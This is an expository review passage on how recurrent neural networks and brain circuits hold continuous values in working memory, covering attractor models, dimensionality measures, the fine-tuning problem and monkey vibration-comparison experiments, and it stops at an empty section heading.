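# Parametric working memory: how neural networks hold a continuous value over a delay

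## Continuous memory and the ways to count its dimensions

Parametric working memory is the ability to hold a continuous value, such as the frequency of a vibration or the direction of a target, for a short time after the stimulus ends. It is part of working memory, the short-term store of information that people and animals are using. "Parametric" means that the values differ by degree. Physiologists have recorded neural activity in monkeys, rodents and flies holding such values, and theorists have built recurrent neural networks (RNNs) that do the same task. RNNs are artificial networks whose units feed back on one another, so that the network's state carries information forward in time. Both groups focus on the delay period, the interval between the end of the stimulus and the moment the animal or network needs the value. Both often describe activity during the delay as low-dimensional,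 but they do not always mean the same thing by the term.

Two tasks with monkeys have shaped the field. In one, the monkey feels a vibration on its fingertip, waits about three seconds, feels a second vibration and reports which had the higher frequency. In the other, it stares at a central spot on a screen while a cue flashes to one side. The spot disappears a few seconds later, and the monkey earns a drink by looking to where the cue had been. Wang (2005), in *Discovering spatial working memory fields in prefrontal cortex*, explains that earlier experimenters had not controlled the monkeys' eye movements, so a monkey could look at the correct location throughout the delay instead of remembering it. Funahashi, Bruce and Goldman-Rakic prevented this in 1989 by requiring monkeys to keep their gaze on the central spot. They found many neurons in the prefrontal cortex that kept firing through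 the delay, each for its own preferred part of the visual field.

Remembering one of a few items is easier than remembering a continuous value. Simons Foundation's *How the Brain Holds On to Working Memory* (2019) describes an experiment in which animals had to lick left or right after a delay. This takes only two separate patterns of activity, and the network can push anything in between towards one of them. Variability across trials fell during the delay, as expected if the network corrects itself this way. A continuous value does not allow this correction. If 45 degrees is a possible memory, so is 45.1, and pulling the second back to the first would erase a difference the animal may need. *Basic mechanisms for graded persistent activity* (Brody, Romo and Kepecs, 2003) explains that nothing holds the activity in place along the continuum of stored values, so noise makes it wander along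 that continuum.

In practice, the distinction between continuous and discrete memory is not sharp. Brody and colleagues point out that many closely spaced stable patterns can approximate a continuum very well. Funahashi and colleagues mostly used eight cue locations, 45 degrees apart, and a brain with eight separate patterns could have solved that version of the task.

### The rate equation

Most models in this literature are variants of one equation for a network of $N$ units:

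$$\tau \frac{dx_i}{dt} = -x_i + \sum_{j=1}^{N} W_{ij}\,\phi(x_j) + \sum_{a=1}^{d} B_{ia}\,u_a(t)$$

Here $x_i$ is the activation of unit $i$, roughly the total input current to a neuron. The function $\phi$ turns activation into a firing rate, $r_i = \phi(x_i)$. Common choices are the S-shaped tanh and a function that stays at zero below a threshold. The weight $W_{ij}$ is the strength of the connection from unit $j$ to unit $i$, positive for excitation and negative for inhibition. The $d$ signals $u_a(t)$ come from outside the network, and $B_{ia}$ sets how strongly signal $a$ affects unit $i$. The term $-x_i$ is a leak. Without input, a unit loses about 63 per cent of its activation in every time constant $\tau$.

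The leak is what makes memory hard. Dinc, Blanco-Pozo and colleagues (2025), in *Latent computing by biological neural networks*, put the time constant of neurons at the scale of milliseconds and that of behaviour at seconds. In this equation a unit on its own would therefore forget the stimulus long before the delay was over, and the feedback through $W$ has to do the remembering. Dinc and colleagues themselves write the equation a little differently, with the firing rate as the state and the nonlinearity outside the sum:

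$$\tau \frac{dr}{dt} = -r + \tanh(Wr + W^{\text{in}}u + b)$$

The change looks cosmetic, but it affects how many dimensions one counts.

During the delay the stimulus is off. The circuit still receives input from other parts of the brain, but modellers usually assume that this input is steady and favours no particular remembered value. The circuit's future then depends only on its present state, and *Attractor and integrator networks in the brain* (Khona and Fiete, 2022) calls such a circuit "effectively autonomous".

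### State space and tuning

The activity of $N$ neurons or units at one moment is a point in an $N$-dimensional state space, which has one axis per unit. The point moves as activity changes and stops where the right-hand side of the rate equation is zero for every unit. Such a pattern of activity is called a fixed point. A manifold is a smooth set of points in this space, such as a curve, ring or surface. The main theories of parametric memory propose that the network has a manifold of fixed points, one for each value, and that nearby activity returns to it.

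The shape of the manifold follows from the neurons' tuning curves, the graphs of firing rate against remembered value. With monotonic tuning, each neuron's rate only rises or only falls as the value grows. As the value goes from low to high, the point in state space moves along an open curve, which is nearly straight if the tuning curves are nearly straight. In the other common arrangement, each neuron has a preferred value, and its rate falls off to either side. When the neurons are ordered by preferred value, the activity at any moment forms a bump whose position encodes the memory. If the value is an angle, the curve in state space closes into a ring.

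*The geometry of cognition* (Bayones, Narain and Rossi-Pool, 2026) reviews recordings from monkey prefrontal cortex in which neurons have monotonic tuning to vibration frequency and the population states lie roughly along a line. When monkeys remember locations, the states lie roughly on a ring, and according to Wang, a Gaussian curve describes the delay activity of single neurons in that task.

### Intrinsic dimension, embedding dimension and slow directions

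Whether a continuous memory is low-dimensional depends on which of three things we count: the numbers needed to specify where the activity is on the manifold, the dimensions of state space the manifold spans, or the directions in which a disturbance fades slowly.

The intrinsic dimension is the number of coordinates needed to specify a point on the manifold. Jazayeri and Ostojic (2021), in *Interpreting neural computations by examining intrinsic and embedding dimensionality of neural activity*, use the ring as their example. One angle specifies any point on the ring, so its intrinsic dimension is 1 however much it twists. A torus has an intrinsic dimension of 2 because specifying a point on it takes two angles.

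One way to estimate the dimension from data is to draw a sphere around a recorded state and count the other states inside it as the radius grows. *Neural manifold analysis of brain circuit dynamics in health and disease* (2022) applies this method. Doubling the radius doubles the count on a curve and quadruples it on a surface, so the exponent of this growth estimates the dimension. Noise disrupts this scaling by scattering points in every direction, and Jazayeri and Ostojic report that most methods seem to overestimate the dimension.

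The embedding dimension is the number of straight directions in state space that the manifold occupies. A flat ring occupies two, a warped ring three or more. The usual tool is principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction along which the activity varies most, then the direction of greatest remaining variance at right angles to it, and so on. Formally these directions are the eigenvectors of the matrix of covariances between neurons, and the eigenvalues $\lambda_1, \lambda_2, \dots$ are the variances along them. Many researchers count how many components they need to reach some share of the total variance, often 80 per cent. The participation ratio avoids choosing a threshold:

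$$PR = \frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}$$

If five directions have equal variance and the rest have none, the dimension is 5. If three directions have variances of 4, 1 and 1, the dimension is 36/18 = 2, because the weaker directions count for less.

Either count depends on what data went into the covariance matrix. Bayones and colleagues note that the largest component of prefrontal delay activity mostly tracks the passage of time and varies little with the remembered frequency. Averaging each neuron's firing rate over the delay before running PCA removes this component, and usually gives a lower count for the same recording.

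The number of slow directions is a property of the dynamics, and one can find it by nudging the state in different directions and measuring how long each nudge lasts. In a network of linear units, where $\phi(x) = x$, suppose that the weights return some pattern of activity multiplied by a factor $g$. The leak removes the pattern while the feedback restores a fraction $g$ of it, so the pattern decays with time constant $\tau/(1-g)$. For $\tau$ = 10 milliseconds, this time constant is a tenth of a second when $g$ is 0.9 and a full second when $g$ is 0.99. When $g$ is exactly 1, the pattern never decays. Khona and Fiete describe how feedback that cancels the leak along one direction gives a line of stable states, and feedback that cancels it equally along two or more gives a plane or its higher-dimensional equivalent. In a nonlinear network, the same calculation applies to small nudges around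 each fixed point.

In a ring of fixed points, each point has one slow direction, which runs along the ring, so the count matches the ring's intrinsic dimension. But this direction changes from point to point, and together the slow directions span as many linear dimensions as the ring itself.

The number of slow directions can differ from the intrinsic dimension. Jazayeri and Ostojic show that responses in the mouse's primary visual cortex to gratings of different orientations lie on a ring. But the animal is looking at the grating during the recording, so the stimulus can hold the activity in place, and the ring is not evidence of a slow direction. A network can also have more slow directions than its activity shows. If it has a plane of stable states, its activity could stay on one line in that plane for a whole experiment. PCA of undisturbed activity would then miss the second direction,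 and finding it would take a perturbation or a model of the dynamics.

### A ring of neurons with Gaussian tuning

The gap between intrinsic and embedding dimension is easy to calculate for a bump code. Take a large number of neurons with preferred angles $\theta_i$ spread evenly around the circle. When the remembered angle is $\theta$, neuron $i$ fires at the rate

$$r_i(\theta) = \exp\left(-\frac{(\theta-\theta_i)^2}{2s^2}\right)$$

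where $s$ is the tuning width in radians and the tails of the curve wrap around the circle. Let every angle be equally likely. A change of angle merely slides the bump along the row of neurons, and for a code with that symmetry the principal components are waves around the ring: one cosine and one sine for each whole number of cycles $k$. The variance along each is the squared strength of that wave in the bump. A Gaussian of width $s$ contains wave $k$ with strength proportional to $\exp(-k^2s^2/2)$, so the variances are proportional to

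$$\exp(-k^2s^2), \qquad k = 1, 2, 3, \dots$$

and each occurs twice. The case $k=0$ is the average activity, which PCA subtracts. De and Chaudhuri (2023), in *Common population codes produce extremely nonlinear neural manifolds*, derive the same expression with the width as a fraction of the circle.

Write $S$ for the sum of $\exp(-k^2s^2)$ over all $k$, and $Q$ for the sum of the squares. Since every variance occurs twice, the participation ratio is $(2S)^2/(2Q) = 2S^2/Q$. For a width of 20 degrees, $s$ = 0.3491 and $s^2$ = 0.1218:

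$$S = 0.885 + 0.614 + 0.334 + 0.142 + 0.048 + 0.012 + \dots = 2.039$$

$$Q = 0.784 + 0.377 + 0.112 + 0.020 + 0.002 + \dots = 1.295$$

$$PR = 2 \times 2.039^2 / 1.295 = 6.42$$

For 60 degrees, $s^2$ = 1.0966 and the first term of the series contributes almost all of the sum. $S$ is 0.3340 + 0.0124 + 0.0001 = 0.3465, $Q$ is 0.1117, and the ratio is 2.15. The table also includes a narrower width and the number of components needed to reach two common thresholds.

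| Tuning width | $S$ | $Q$ | Participation ratio | Components for 80% of variance | Components for 95% | Intrinsic dimension |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10° | 4.578 | 3.090 | 13.56 | 10 | 16 | 1 |
| 20° | 2.039 | 1.295 | 6.42 | 5 | 8 | 1 |
| 60° | 0.3465 | 0.1117 | 2.15 | 2 | 2 | 1 |

All three populations remember one angle. With 60-degree tuning, the ring is close to a flat circle, with 96 per cent of its variance in a single plane. *Superlinear Precision and Memory in Simple Population Codes* (2020) points out that narrower tuning makes the curve in state space longer. The neurons' range of firing rates stays the same, so the longer curve has to bend through more dimensions to fit. *Neural tuning and representational geometry* (2021) shows that stretching and squeezing only the stimulus scale, so that some values get more neurons and sharper tuning than others, moves the states along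 the same manifold. Changing the width or height of the tuning curves independently of that scale changes the manifold.

So an embedding dimension of six is not evidence that a population holds six variables. De and Chaudhuri find that when tuning is narrow, the number of components needed to explain a fixed share of the variance grows in inverse proportion to the tuning width. It also grows exponentially with the number of variables. For eight variables and broad Gaussian tuning, explaining 95 per cent of the variance takes more than 600,000 components. They expect the overestimate to be modest for head-direction cells, which signal which way an animal is facing and have fairly broad tuning. Even for these cells, *A unifying perspective on neural manifolds and circuits for cognition* (Langdon, Genkin and Engel, 2023) describes the ring of activity in mice as twisting through many dimensions,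 and notes that some of the cells have several preferred directions.

### Low-rank connectivity

Theorists often build low dimension into a network through its weights. The rank of the matrix $W$ is the number of independent patterns that the feedback can produce. A network of rank $R$ has weights of the form

$$W = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{p=1}^{R} m^{(p)} n^{(p)\top}$$

where each $n^{(p)}$ and $m^{(p)}$ is a list of $N$ numbers. Mastrogiuseppe and Ostojic (2017), in *Linking connectivity, dynamics and computations in low-rank recurrent neural networks*, studied networks whose weights are the sum of a random part and a part like this one, and showed how to infer the dynamics from the geometry of the connections.

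In the feedback, $n^{(p)}$ first combines all the firing rates into one weighted sum, $\kappa_p$, and $m^{(p)}$ then sends that number back to all the units, scaled differently for each. The feedback is therefore always a mixture of $R$ fixed patterns, whatever the $N$ rates are. The outside signals add at most $d$ more patterns. Only the leak acts on anything else in the activations, so it decays within a few time constants. Pellegrino and Chadwick (2025), in *RNNs perform task computations by dynamically warping neural representations*, conclude that the state stays close to a flat space of $R + d$ dimensions, which limits its embedding dimension.

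The rank sets only an upper limit on a manifold's intrinsic dimension, because a manifold cannot have more dimensions than the flat space that contains it. Dinc and colleagues trained a rank-2 network to remember two binary switches, and it formed four separate fixed points, a set of dimension 0. Another rank-2 network could hold a ring, which has dimension 1, or a patch of the plane, which has dimension 2.

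The inputs set a separate limit on intrinsic dimension. Pellegrino and Chadwick prove that if the input signals, taken as whole histories over a trial, form a manifold of dimension $m$, and the network always starts from the same state, then its states lie on a manifold of dimension at most $m+1$, where the extra dimension is time. In a noiseless model of the vibration task where trials differ only in the first frequency, activity up to the end of the delay therefore has intrinsic dimension at most 2, even if $W$ has full rank.

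The limit on embedding dimension applies to the activations $x$, whereas physiologists record firing rates. A ring network with weights $W_{ij}$ proportional to $\cos(\theta_i - \theta_j)$ shows the difference. Its rank is 2, because $\cos(\theta_i - \theta_j) = \cos\theta_i\cos\theta_j + \sin\theta_i\sin\theta_j$. If every unit receives the same steady input, the activations during the delay form a circle in a plane, and their participation ratio is 2. But if $\phi$ silences every unit below a threshold, the firing rates form a bump narrower than a cosine, and the variance spreads into more pairs of sine and cosine waves, as it did for the Gaussian ring. In Dinc and colleagues' version of the equation, the firing rates are the state, so the state can leave the plane. Low-rank connections can therefore produce recordings with a high embedding dimension.

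The sum $R + d$ is small only if $d$ is small, but a cortical area receives input from a great many neurons elsewhere in the brain, including during a delay. Wan and Rosenbaum (2025), in *High-dimensional dynamics in low-dimensional networks*, analysed low-rank networks under input that varies in many directions and found that the response can also be high-dimensional. In many of these networks, activity was weakest along the directions that the low-rank weights pick out.

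## Line and ring attractors in theory, 1977 to 2002

The simplest circuit that can hold a continuous value is a single unit that excites itself. Suppose that the unit is linear and that its connection to itself has weight $w$. The rate equation then becomes

$$\tau \frac{dx}{dt} = -x + wx + u(t)$$

The weight $w$ plays the same part as the feedback factor $g$ in the earlier calculation of slow directions, so once the input $u$ ends the activation decays with time constant $\tau/(1-w)$:

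$$x(t) = x(0)\,e^{-(1-w)t/\tau}$$

Let $\tau$ be 100 milliseconds, roughly how long current flows through NMDA receptors, the slowest of the main excitatory receptors in the cortex. With $w$ = 0.99, the effective time constant is 10 seconds, and about 61 per cent of the signal is left after 5 seconds. With $w$ = 0.999, about 95 per cent is left. With $w$ = 1.01, the feedback more than replaces the loss, and the signal grows by 65 per cent in 5 seconds.

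When $w$ is exactly 1, the leak and the feedback cancel and only the input can change the activation:

$$x(t) = x(0) + \frac{1}{\tau}\int_0^t u(s)\,ds$$

The unit now holds any value indefinitely. It also adds up its past input, so theorists often call such a circuit an integrator.

### A line of stable eye positions

The best-studied neural integrator controls the eyes. In *Model for a robust neural integrator*, Koulakov, Raghavachari and colleagues (2002) describe how groups of brainstem neurons turn brief head-velocity signals into steady firing that holds the eyes at a new angle. The neurons start firing at different gaze angles, and each fires faster as the angle grows. Seung (1996) explained the steady firing as a line attractor, with one fixed point for each eye position.

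A network of rank 1 shows what a line attractor requires. Let the weights be $W_{ij} = m_i n_j/N$, and give each unit a constant background input $b_i$. The feedback is always a multiple of the pattern $m$, so after a few time constants the activations have the form $x_i = m_i E + b_i$, where the single number $E$ encodes eye position. Putting this into the rate equation gives

$$\tau \frac{dE}{dt} = -E + F(E), \qquad F(E) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j} n_j\,\phi(m_j E + b_j)$$

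Every eye position is stable in the dark only if $F(E) = E$ across the whole range. For linear units without background input, this reduces to $\frac{1}{N}\sum_j n_j m_j = 1$, which is again the condition $w = 1$.

Real neurons have thresholds, which make the condition harder to meet. As $E$ grows, more neurons start to fire and $F$ gets steeper, so something has to flatten it. Seung, Lee and colleagues (2000), in *Stability of the Memory of Eye Position in a Recurrent Network*, used the saturation of synapses, which pass on less and less of each further increase in firing. They tuned a network of spiking neurons so that saturation and thresholds offset each other. Activity drifted very slowly along the resulting one-dimensional manifold, so the manifold only approximated a line of fixed points.

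In this model, the activations lie on a straight line, so their embedding dimension is 1. The firing rates lie on a line that bends wherever another neuron crosses its threshold, so they have a higher embedding dimension, but they still encode one number.

### Local excitation and broad inhibition

A line attractor suits neurons with monotonic tuning. For neurons that each prefer one value, the theory goes back to Amari (1977), in *Dynamics of Pattern Formation in Lateral-Inhibition Type Neural Fields*. Amari treated the neurons as a continuous field along a line. Neurons excite their near neighbours and inhibit those further away, and the strength $w(x-y)$ depends only on the distance between them. If $v(x,t)$ is the average membrane potential at position $x$, then

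$$\tau \frac{\partial v}{\partial t} = -v + \int w(x-y)\,f(v(y))\,dy + h$$

Here $f$ is 1 where the potential is above zero and 0 elsewhere, and $h$ is a steady background level, usually negative.

Suppose that a bump of active neurons stretches from 0 to $a$. A neuron at its edge receives input from active neurons at every distance between 0 and $a$. Write $A(a)$ for the sum of that input, the integral of $w$ from 0 to $a$. At the edge of a stationary bump the potential must be exactly zero, so

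$$A(a) + h = 0$$

For example, let $w$ be 3 at distances below 1 and −1 at distances from 1 to 10, with $h = -2$. Then $A(a)$ rises as $3a$ until $a = 1$ and falls as $4-a$ after that, so it equals 2 at $a = 2/3$ and $a = 2$. Between these widths, the neurons at the bump's edges receive more input than they need to reach threshold, so the bump spreads. Above 2, they receive too little, so the bump shrinks. A bump that starts narrower than 2/3 dies out, and one that starts wider settles at a width of 2, whatever width the stimulus gave it.

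The background level $h$ determines whether a bump can exist. If $h$ is below −3 in this example, all activity dies out. If it is slightly above zero, the silent state disappears and the field fills with a repeating pattern of activity. Amari used the all-or-nothing function $f$ for convenience and argued that a smooth, saturating function gives the same kinds of behaviour.

A bump that solves the equation is still a solution when moved along the line, because $w$ depends only on distance. When the ends of the line join, the field becomes a ring and the bump can rest at any angle. Amari showed that a weak, uneven input pushes the bump towards the side where the input is stronger, until both edges receive the same amount. A cue can position the bump in this way, but a slightly uneven input during the delay would also move it away from the remembered value.

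The same argument gives the slow direction of the ring. Let $U(\theta)$ be a stationary bump in a network with a smooth response function $\phi$:

$$U(\theta) = \int w(\theta-\theta')\,\phi(U(\theta'))\,d\theta' + h$$

Differentiating with respect to $\theta$ gives

$$U'(\theta) = \int w(\theta-\theta')\,\phi'(U(\theta'))\,U'(\theta')\,d\theta'$$

The right-hand side is the feedback's response to a small disturbance with the shape $U'$, which is the shape of the difference between a very slightly shifted bump and the original. The feedback returns this disturbance multiplied by exactly 1, so the leak and the feedback cancel for sideways shifts, as they did in the single unit with $w = 1$. Here they cancel because of the symmetry of the connections.

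### The cosine ring

Hansel and Sompolinsky (1998), in *Modeling Feature Selectivity in Local Cortical Circuits*, credit Amari with pioneering the analysis of localised patterns and list later uses of it, among them models of vision, arm movements and the sense of direction. The vision model, by Ben-Yishai, Lev Bar-Or and Sompolinsky (1995), in *Theory of orientation tuning in visual cortex*, has become a standard form of the ring because one can solve it by hand. Each neuron prefers one orientation of a bar, and the connection between neurons that prefer $\theta$ and $\theta'$ has strength

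$$J(\theta-\theta') = -J_0 + J_2 \cos 2(\theta-\theta')$$

The 2 is there because a bar looks the same after half a turn. A neuron is silent below a threshold, and its output rises with slope $\beta$ above that threshold.

Suppose that all the neurons are active and equally excited, and that noise adds a faint wave $\cos 2\theta$ to their activity. The connections return this wave multiplied by $\beta J_2/2$. If $J_2$ is less than $2/\beta$, the wave fades and the ring holds no orientation. If $J_2$ is greater, the wave grows until neurons in its trough fall silent and stop contributing to the feedback. When the active neurons extend to an angle $\theta_c$ on either side of the peak, the wave comes back multiplied by a smaller factor, and the growth stops when that factor reaches 1:

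$$\frac{\beta J_2}{\pi}\left(\theta_c - \tfrac{1}{4}\sin 4\theta_c\right) = 1$$

In one simulation, Ben-Yishai and colleagues used $\beta$ = 0.1 and $J_2$ = 112 to match the tuning of neurons in the cat's visual cortex. These values give a $\theta_c$ of about 29 degrees. A stronger uniform input makes the bump taller without changing its width. The peak can sit at any position, and they called this regime the "marginal phase" because no barrier separates one position from the next.

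Their model described vision rather than memory, so a weak oriented input normally set the bump's position. When they changed that input from 0 to 60 degrees, the bump moved through the orientations in between, at 200 to 400 degrees a second if the basic time constant is 5 milliseconds. In a version without orientation-specific feedback, the old peak faded while a new one grew at 60 degrees, and the neurons in between stayed silent. The two mechanisms can therefore produce the same steady tuning but respond differently when the input changes.

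Zhang's 1996 theory applied the ring to head-direction cells and added a way to turn the bump. If each neuron's outgoing connections are centred a small angle $\gamma$ to one side of its preferred direction, the feedback keeps rebuilding the bump slightly further along. The bump then moves at a speed of about $\gamma/\tau$ with almost no change of shape. With a time constant $\tau$ of 10 milliseconds, an offset of 3.6 degrees turns the bump through a full circle every second. If signals about the animal's turning control the offset, the ring adds up turns the way the eye circuit adds up velocities.

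### Noise and spiking neurons

Noise can push a bump in many directions in state space. The network quickly undoes a push that makes the bump taller or wider, but it does not undo a sideways push. Divide the delay into short intervals of length $\Delta t$, and let noise move the bump in each one by a random amount with mean zero and variance $2D\,\Delta t$. If the movements are independent, their variances add:

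$$\text{Var}[\theta(t)-\theta(0)] = 2Dt$$

The bump diffuses, and its typical error grows with the square root of the delay. If each neuron has its own independent noise, averaging across $N$ neurons makes $D$ proportional to $1/N$. A line attractor with $w$ equal to 1 diffuses in the same way. *Capture of fixation by rotational flow*, a paper on small eye movements during steady gaze, reports that Seung's account treated part of this jitter as a random walk along the attractor. Setting $w$ just below 1 would eventually limit the variance but also pull every memory towards the same value.

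Ben-Yishai and colleagues worked out how this wandering should affect the correlations between pairs of neurons. When the bump moves to the right, neurons on its right flank fire more and neurons on its left flank fire less. The firing rates of two neurons on the same flank should therefore rise and fall together, while those of two neurons on opposite flanks should be negatively correlated, even if the neurons excite each other. Khona and Fiete review the later experiments that tested attractor models in the brain.

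In 2000, Compte, Brunel, Goldman-Rakic and Wang built a ring network of spiking neurons to reproduce the recordings that Funahashi, Bruce and Goldman-Rakic had made in monkeys remembering locations. The network usually had 2,048 excitatory and 512 inhibitory neurons. Excitatory neurons with similar preferred locations had stronger connections, and inhibition spread evenly around the ring. Before the cue, the neurons fired a few spikes a second, whatever their preferred location. A cue lasting a quarter of a second produced a bump of activity that persisted through a delay of almost nine seconds, with a peak of about 20 spikes a second. A cue five times as wide left a bump of the same width, as Amari's analysis would predict. At the end of the delay, a burst of excitation to every neuron triggered enough inhibition to erase the memory.

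This network needed the slow NMDA receptors to stay stable. When they carried less than about three-quarters of the excitatory charge between neurons, the neurons began to fire in synchrony, at about 40 cycles a second in one simulation. When they carried only half, the oscillations grew until the memory collapsed. The oscillations arose because the fast excitatory current raised activity in surges, and the slower inhibition arrived too late to control them.

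The bump also drifted. After four seconds it had moved by about 20 degrees on average in a network of 1,024 neurons, 15 degrees with 2,048 and less than 10 degrees with 4,096, which is consistent with a variance proportional to $1/N$. If the 15 degrees for 2,048 neurons is a standard deviation, the variance grows by about 56 square degrees per second, and the error after one second is 7.5 degrees. Strengthening the NMDA connections by 20 per cent and inhibition by 40 per cent reduced the drift, made the memory more resistant to distracting stimuli and narrowed the tuning curves from 40 to 30 degrees. For Gaussian tuning, this narrowing raises the participation ratio of the ring, a measure of its embedding dimension, from 3.0 to 4.1, while the intrinsic dimension stays at 1.

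### From a ring to a torus

One way for a network to remember two angles at once is to give each neuron a preferred pair of angles, arrange the neurons on a sheet whose opposite edges join, and make the connections depend only on the differences between preferred angles. A bump of activity can then rest anywhere on the sheet, so its possible positions form a torus. By the symmetry argument, there are two slow directions at every point instead of one, and noise makes the bump diffuse along both.

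Two separate rings would also give a torus of fixed points, because every position on one can occur with every position on the other. At 100 neurons per angle, two rings need 200 neurons, while the sheet needs 10,000. Both have an intrinsic dimension of 2, but their embedding dimensions differ. With Gaussian tuning of 40 degrees and independent, evenly distributed angles, the participation ratio is 6.0 for two equal rings and 13.3 for the sheet.

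### The fine-tuning problem

Continuous attractors have a fine-tuning problem because they require an exact equality at every point. On a line attractor, $F(E)$ must equal $E$ throughout the range. If the feedback weakens by 1 per cent, so that $F(E) = 0.99E$, the only fixed point left is $E = 0$. Other small errors leave $F(E)$ equal to $E$ at only a few separate values, and the activity drifts to one of the stable ones. Almost any change in the weights, however small, has one of these two effects.

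If the synaptic error is small enough, the memory drifts slowly and remains usable. Koulakov and colleagues put the time constant of the drift at $\tau_f/\varepsilon$, where $\tau_f$ is the time constant of the feedback and $\varepsilon$ is the fractional error in the synapses. They calculate that even with a $\tau_f$ of 100 milliseconds, the synapses must be accurate to better than 1 per cent to match the steadiness of real gaze. Brody and colleagues report that changing the connection strengths by as little as 1 per cent in the spiking model of Seung, Lee and colleagues made the predicted eye position drift too fast to match that of goldfish. Brody and colleagues considered such precision biologically unrealistic.

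A ring attractor tolerates some errors that would destroy a line attractor. If $J_2$ in the cosine ring rises by 1 per cent, $\theta_c$ falls by about 0.1 degrees, but the bump can still rest at any angle because the weights still depend only on differences between preferred orientations. Errors that break this symmetry do much more harm. In Zhang's scheme, an unwanted offset of one degree with a time constant of 100 milliseconds moves the bump 10 degrees per second, or 30 degrees over a three-second delay. If the errors vary from neuron to neuron, some angles become more stable than others and the bump drifts towards them.

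Brody and colleagues explain the problem with an energy landscape. Its height is a quantity $L$, called a Lyapunov function, that always falls as the network's state changes, so the state moves like a marble rolling downhill in thick syrup. A memory for two items has two separate wells. A line attractor is a valley with a flat floor, and a ring attractor is a valley that closes into a loop. The walls return the marble to the floor after a disturbance, but no force acts along the floor, so noise can move the marble freely along it. A slight tilt makes the marble roll steadily in one direction, and slight unevenness leaves only a few low points where it can stop. The same tilt or unevenness hardly changes the two wells.

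The landscape picture does not apply to every network. Brody and colleagues note that $L$ always exists near a stable point but may have no precise value farther away. For example, in a ring whose connections all have the same offset, the bump circles forever, so no landscape can describe its motion, because a surface cannot slope downhill all the way around a loop.

The brain might keep the weights accurate by constantly correcting them. *Continuous attractors and oculomotor control* proposes that synaptic plasticity maintains the tuning. The eyes have an obvious error signal, because the image slips across the retina when gaze drifts. *Lyapunov theory demonstrating a fundamental limit on the speed of systems consolidation* suggests that visual errors reaching the cerebellum could guide the correction. According to Brody and colleagues, Renart, Song and Wang proposed using mechanisms by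 which each cell regulates itself. Brody and colleagues accept that a learning rule can change which parameters have to be precise, but argue that it cannot remove the need for precision. Later work examines how much memory survives when the attractor is only approximate.

### A chain of stable states

Koulakov and colleagues avoided the problem by replacing the flat valley with a row of small wells. They built the network from units with two stable states, silent and active. Each unit switches on when its input rises above one threshold and off only when the input falls below a lower one. Between the thresholds, its state depends on its history, a property called hysteresis. The thresholds differ from unit to unit, so the number of active units can encode the remembered value.

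The gap between a unit's two thresholds gives the feedback room for error. Suppose that the switching-on thresholds are evenly spread over a range $R$ of input currents, that the gap has width $\Delta I$ in every unit, and that each active unit adds the same amount of current to the feedback. With perfectly matched feedback, switching on one more unit raises the current by exactly the spacing between thresholds. With imperfect feedback the mismatch builds up as more units switch on, but no unit changes state by mistake until the mismatch exceeds the margin. If the current starts in the middle of the gap, the margin is $\Delta I/2$ in either direction, and the feedback strength can be wrong by a fraction of about

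$$\frac{\Delta I}{2R}$$

A gap one-fifth as wide as the range would allow an error of 10 per cent either way.

Koulakov and colleagues simulated two biological versions. In one, each of 100 units consisted of three spiking neurons that strongly excited one another. The number of active units did not drift when the strength of the wider feedback changed by 8 per cent in either direction. In the other, single neurons had two stable states because current through NMDA receptors depends on voltage. This network tolerated feedback changes of 20 per cent, and it worked even when they drew the neurons' properties at random from suitable distributions, because the variation spread out the thresholds.

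The wells also stop diffusion as long as the noise is too weak to push the state from one to the next, but they limit the network to certain values. If 100 wells lie evenly around a circle, they are 3.6 degrees apart, and rounding to the nearest adds an error of at most 1.8 degrees. This is small compared with the 15 degrees of drift in the spiking ring after four seconds. A real input that is too weak to switch any unit also does not change the stored value. The memory tolerates changes in feedback strength, but these changes alter the network's response to an input. In the first simulation, Koulakov and colleagues had to adjust the input pulses each time they changed the feedback to keep the steps in activity uniform.

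Strictly, such a set of fixed points has dimension 0 because its points are isolated. With 100 wells close together, the recorded states could still look like a line or a ring, and counting principal components would not reveal the gaps.

Hysteresis offers a better test. A neuron's firing rate should jump suddenly when the eye moves slowly in the direction that activates it, then drop by a smaller amount when the eye moves slowly back and the neuron stops firing. Koulakov and colleagues also predicted that low doses of a drug that weakens synapses would leave the memory working, whereas a finely tuned network would start to drift. Researchers had earlier injected current into single goldfish neurons and found no sign of two stable states. Koulakov and colleagues argued that this did not rule out the model, because a group of neurons may have two states even if no single member does, and a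 single neuron may have them only at the gaze angle where it starts to fire.

The jumps in firing rate were a weakness of the early versions. In *Robust persistent neural activity in a model integrator with multiple hysteretic dendrites*, Goldman and colleagues (2003) moved the switches into the dendrites, the branches on which a neuron receives its inputs. With many switches per neuron, the firing rate could change in smaller steps while the memory stayed robust. Brody and colleagues point to a related result by Egorov and colleagues, who blocked communication between neurons in slices of rat brain and added the drug carbachol to the bath. Single neurons of the entorhinal cortex could then keep firing at many different steady rates, so a single cell can hold a graded value without feedback from a network.

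## Monkeys comparing two vibrations, 1999 to 2005

The line attractor began as a theory of the brainstem circuit that holds the eyes still. In 1999, Romo, Brody, Hernández and Lemus described neurons in the monkey prefrontal cortex whose firing rates similarly hold a remembered vibration frequency. *Timing and Neural Encoding of Somatosensory Parametric Working Memory* (Brody, Hernández and colleagues, 2003) gives a longer account of the experiment and adds a fifth monkey to the original four.

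At the start of a trial, a probe comes down on the hairless skin of one finger, and the monkey presses a key with its free hand to show that it is ready. The probe vibrates for half a second at a frequency $f_1$. After a delay of three or sometimes six seconds, it vibrates for another half second at a frequency $f_2$. The monkey then lets go of the key and presses one of two buttons to report which frequency was higher. The first frequency ranged from 10 to 34 Hz, usually in steps of 4 Hz. People feel vibrations in this range as a flutter, while frequencies outside it feel different and excite different skin receptors.

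The correct button depends on $f_2$, so the monkey cannot plan its movement during the delay. This is an advantage over the eye-movement task, in which the monkey knows from the cue where to look. In one set of stimuli, Romo's group chose the pairs so that the monkey could not infer the answer from $f_1$ alone. They also made the fifth monkey wait three seconds after $f_2$ before responding, to separate the comparison from the movement. Neither change noticeably affected activity in the first delay. Trained monkeys can distinguish frequencies that differ by 2 to 4 Hz, but the pairs used during recording differed by more than that, and the monkeys got most of them right.

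The electrodes went into the inferior convexity, on the lower outer side of the prefrontal cortex. In 557 (40 per cent) of the 1,379 recordings from all five monkeys, the firing rate during the delay rose or fell steadily with $f_1$. The experimenters mostly recorded from neurons that already seemed to respond to the task, so the share across the whole area is probably lower.

### Plus and minus neurons

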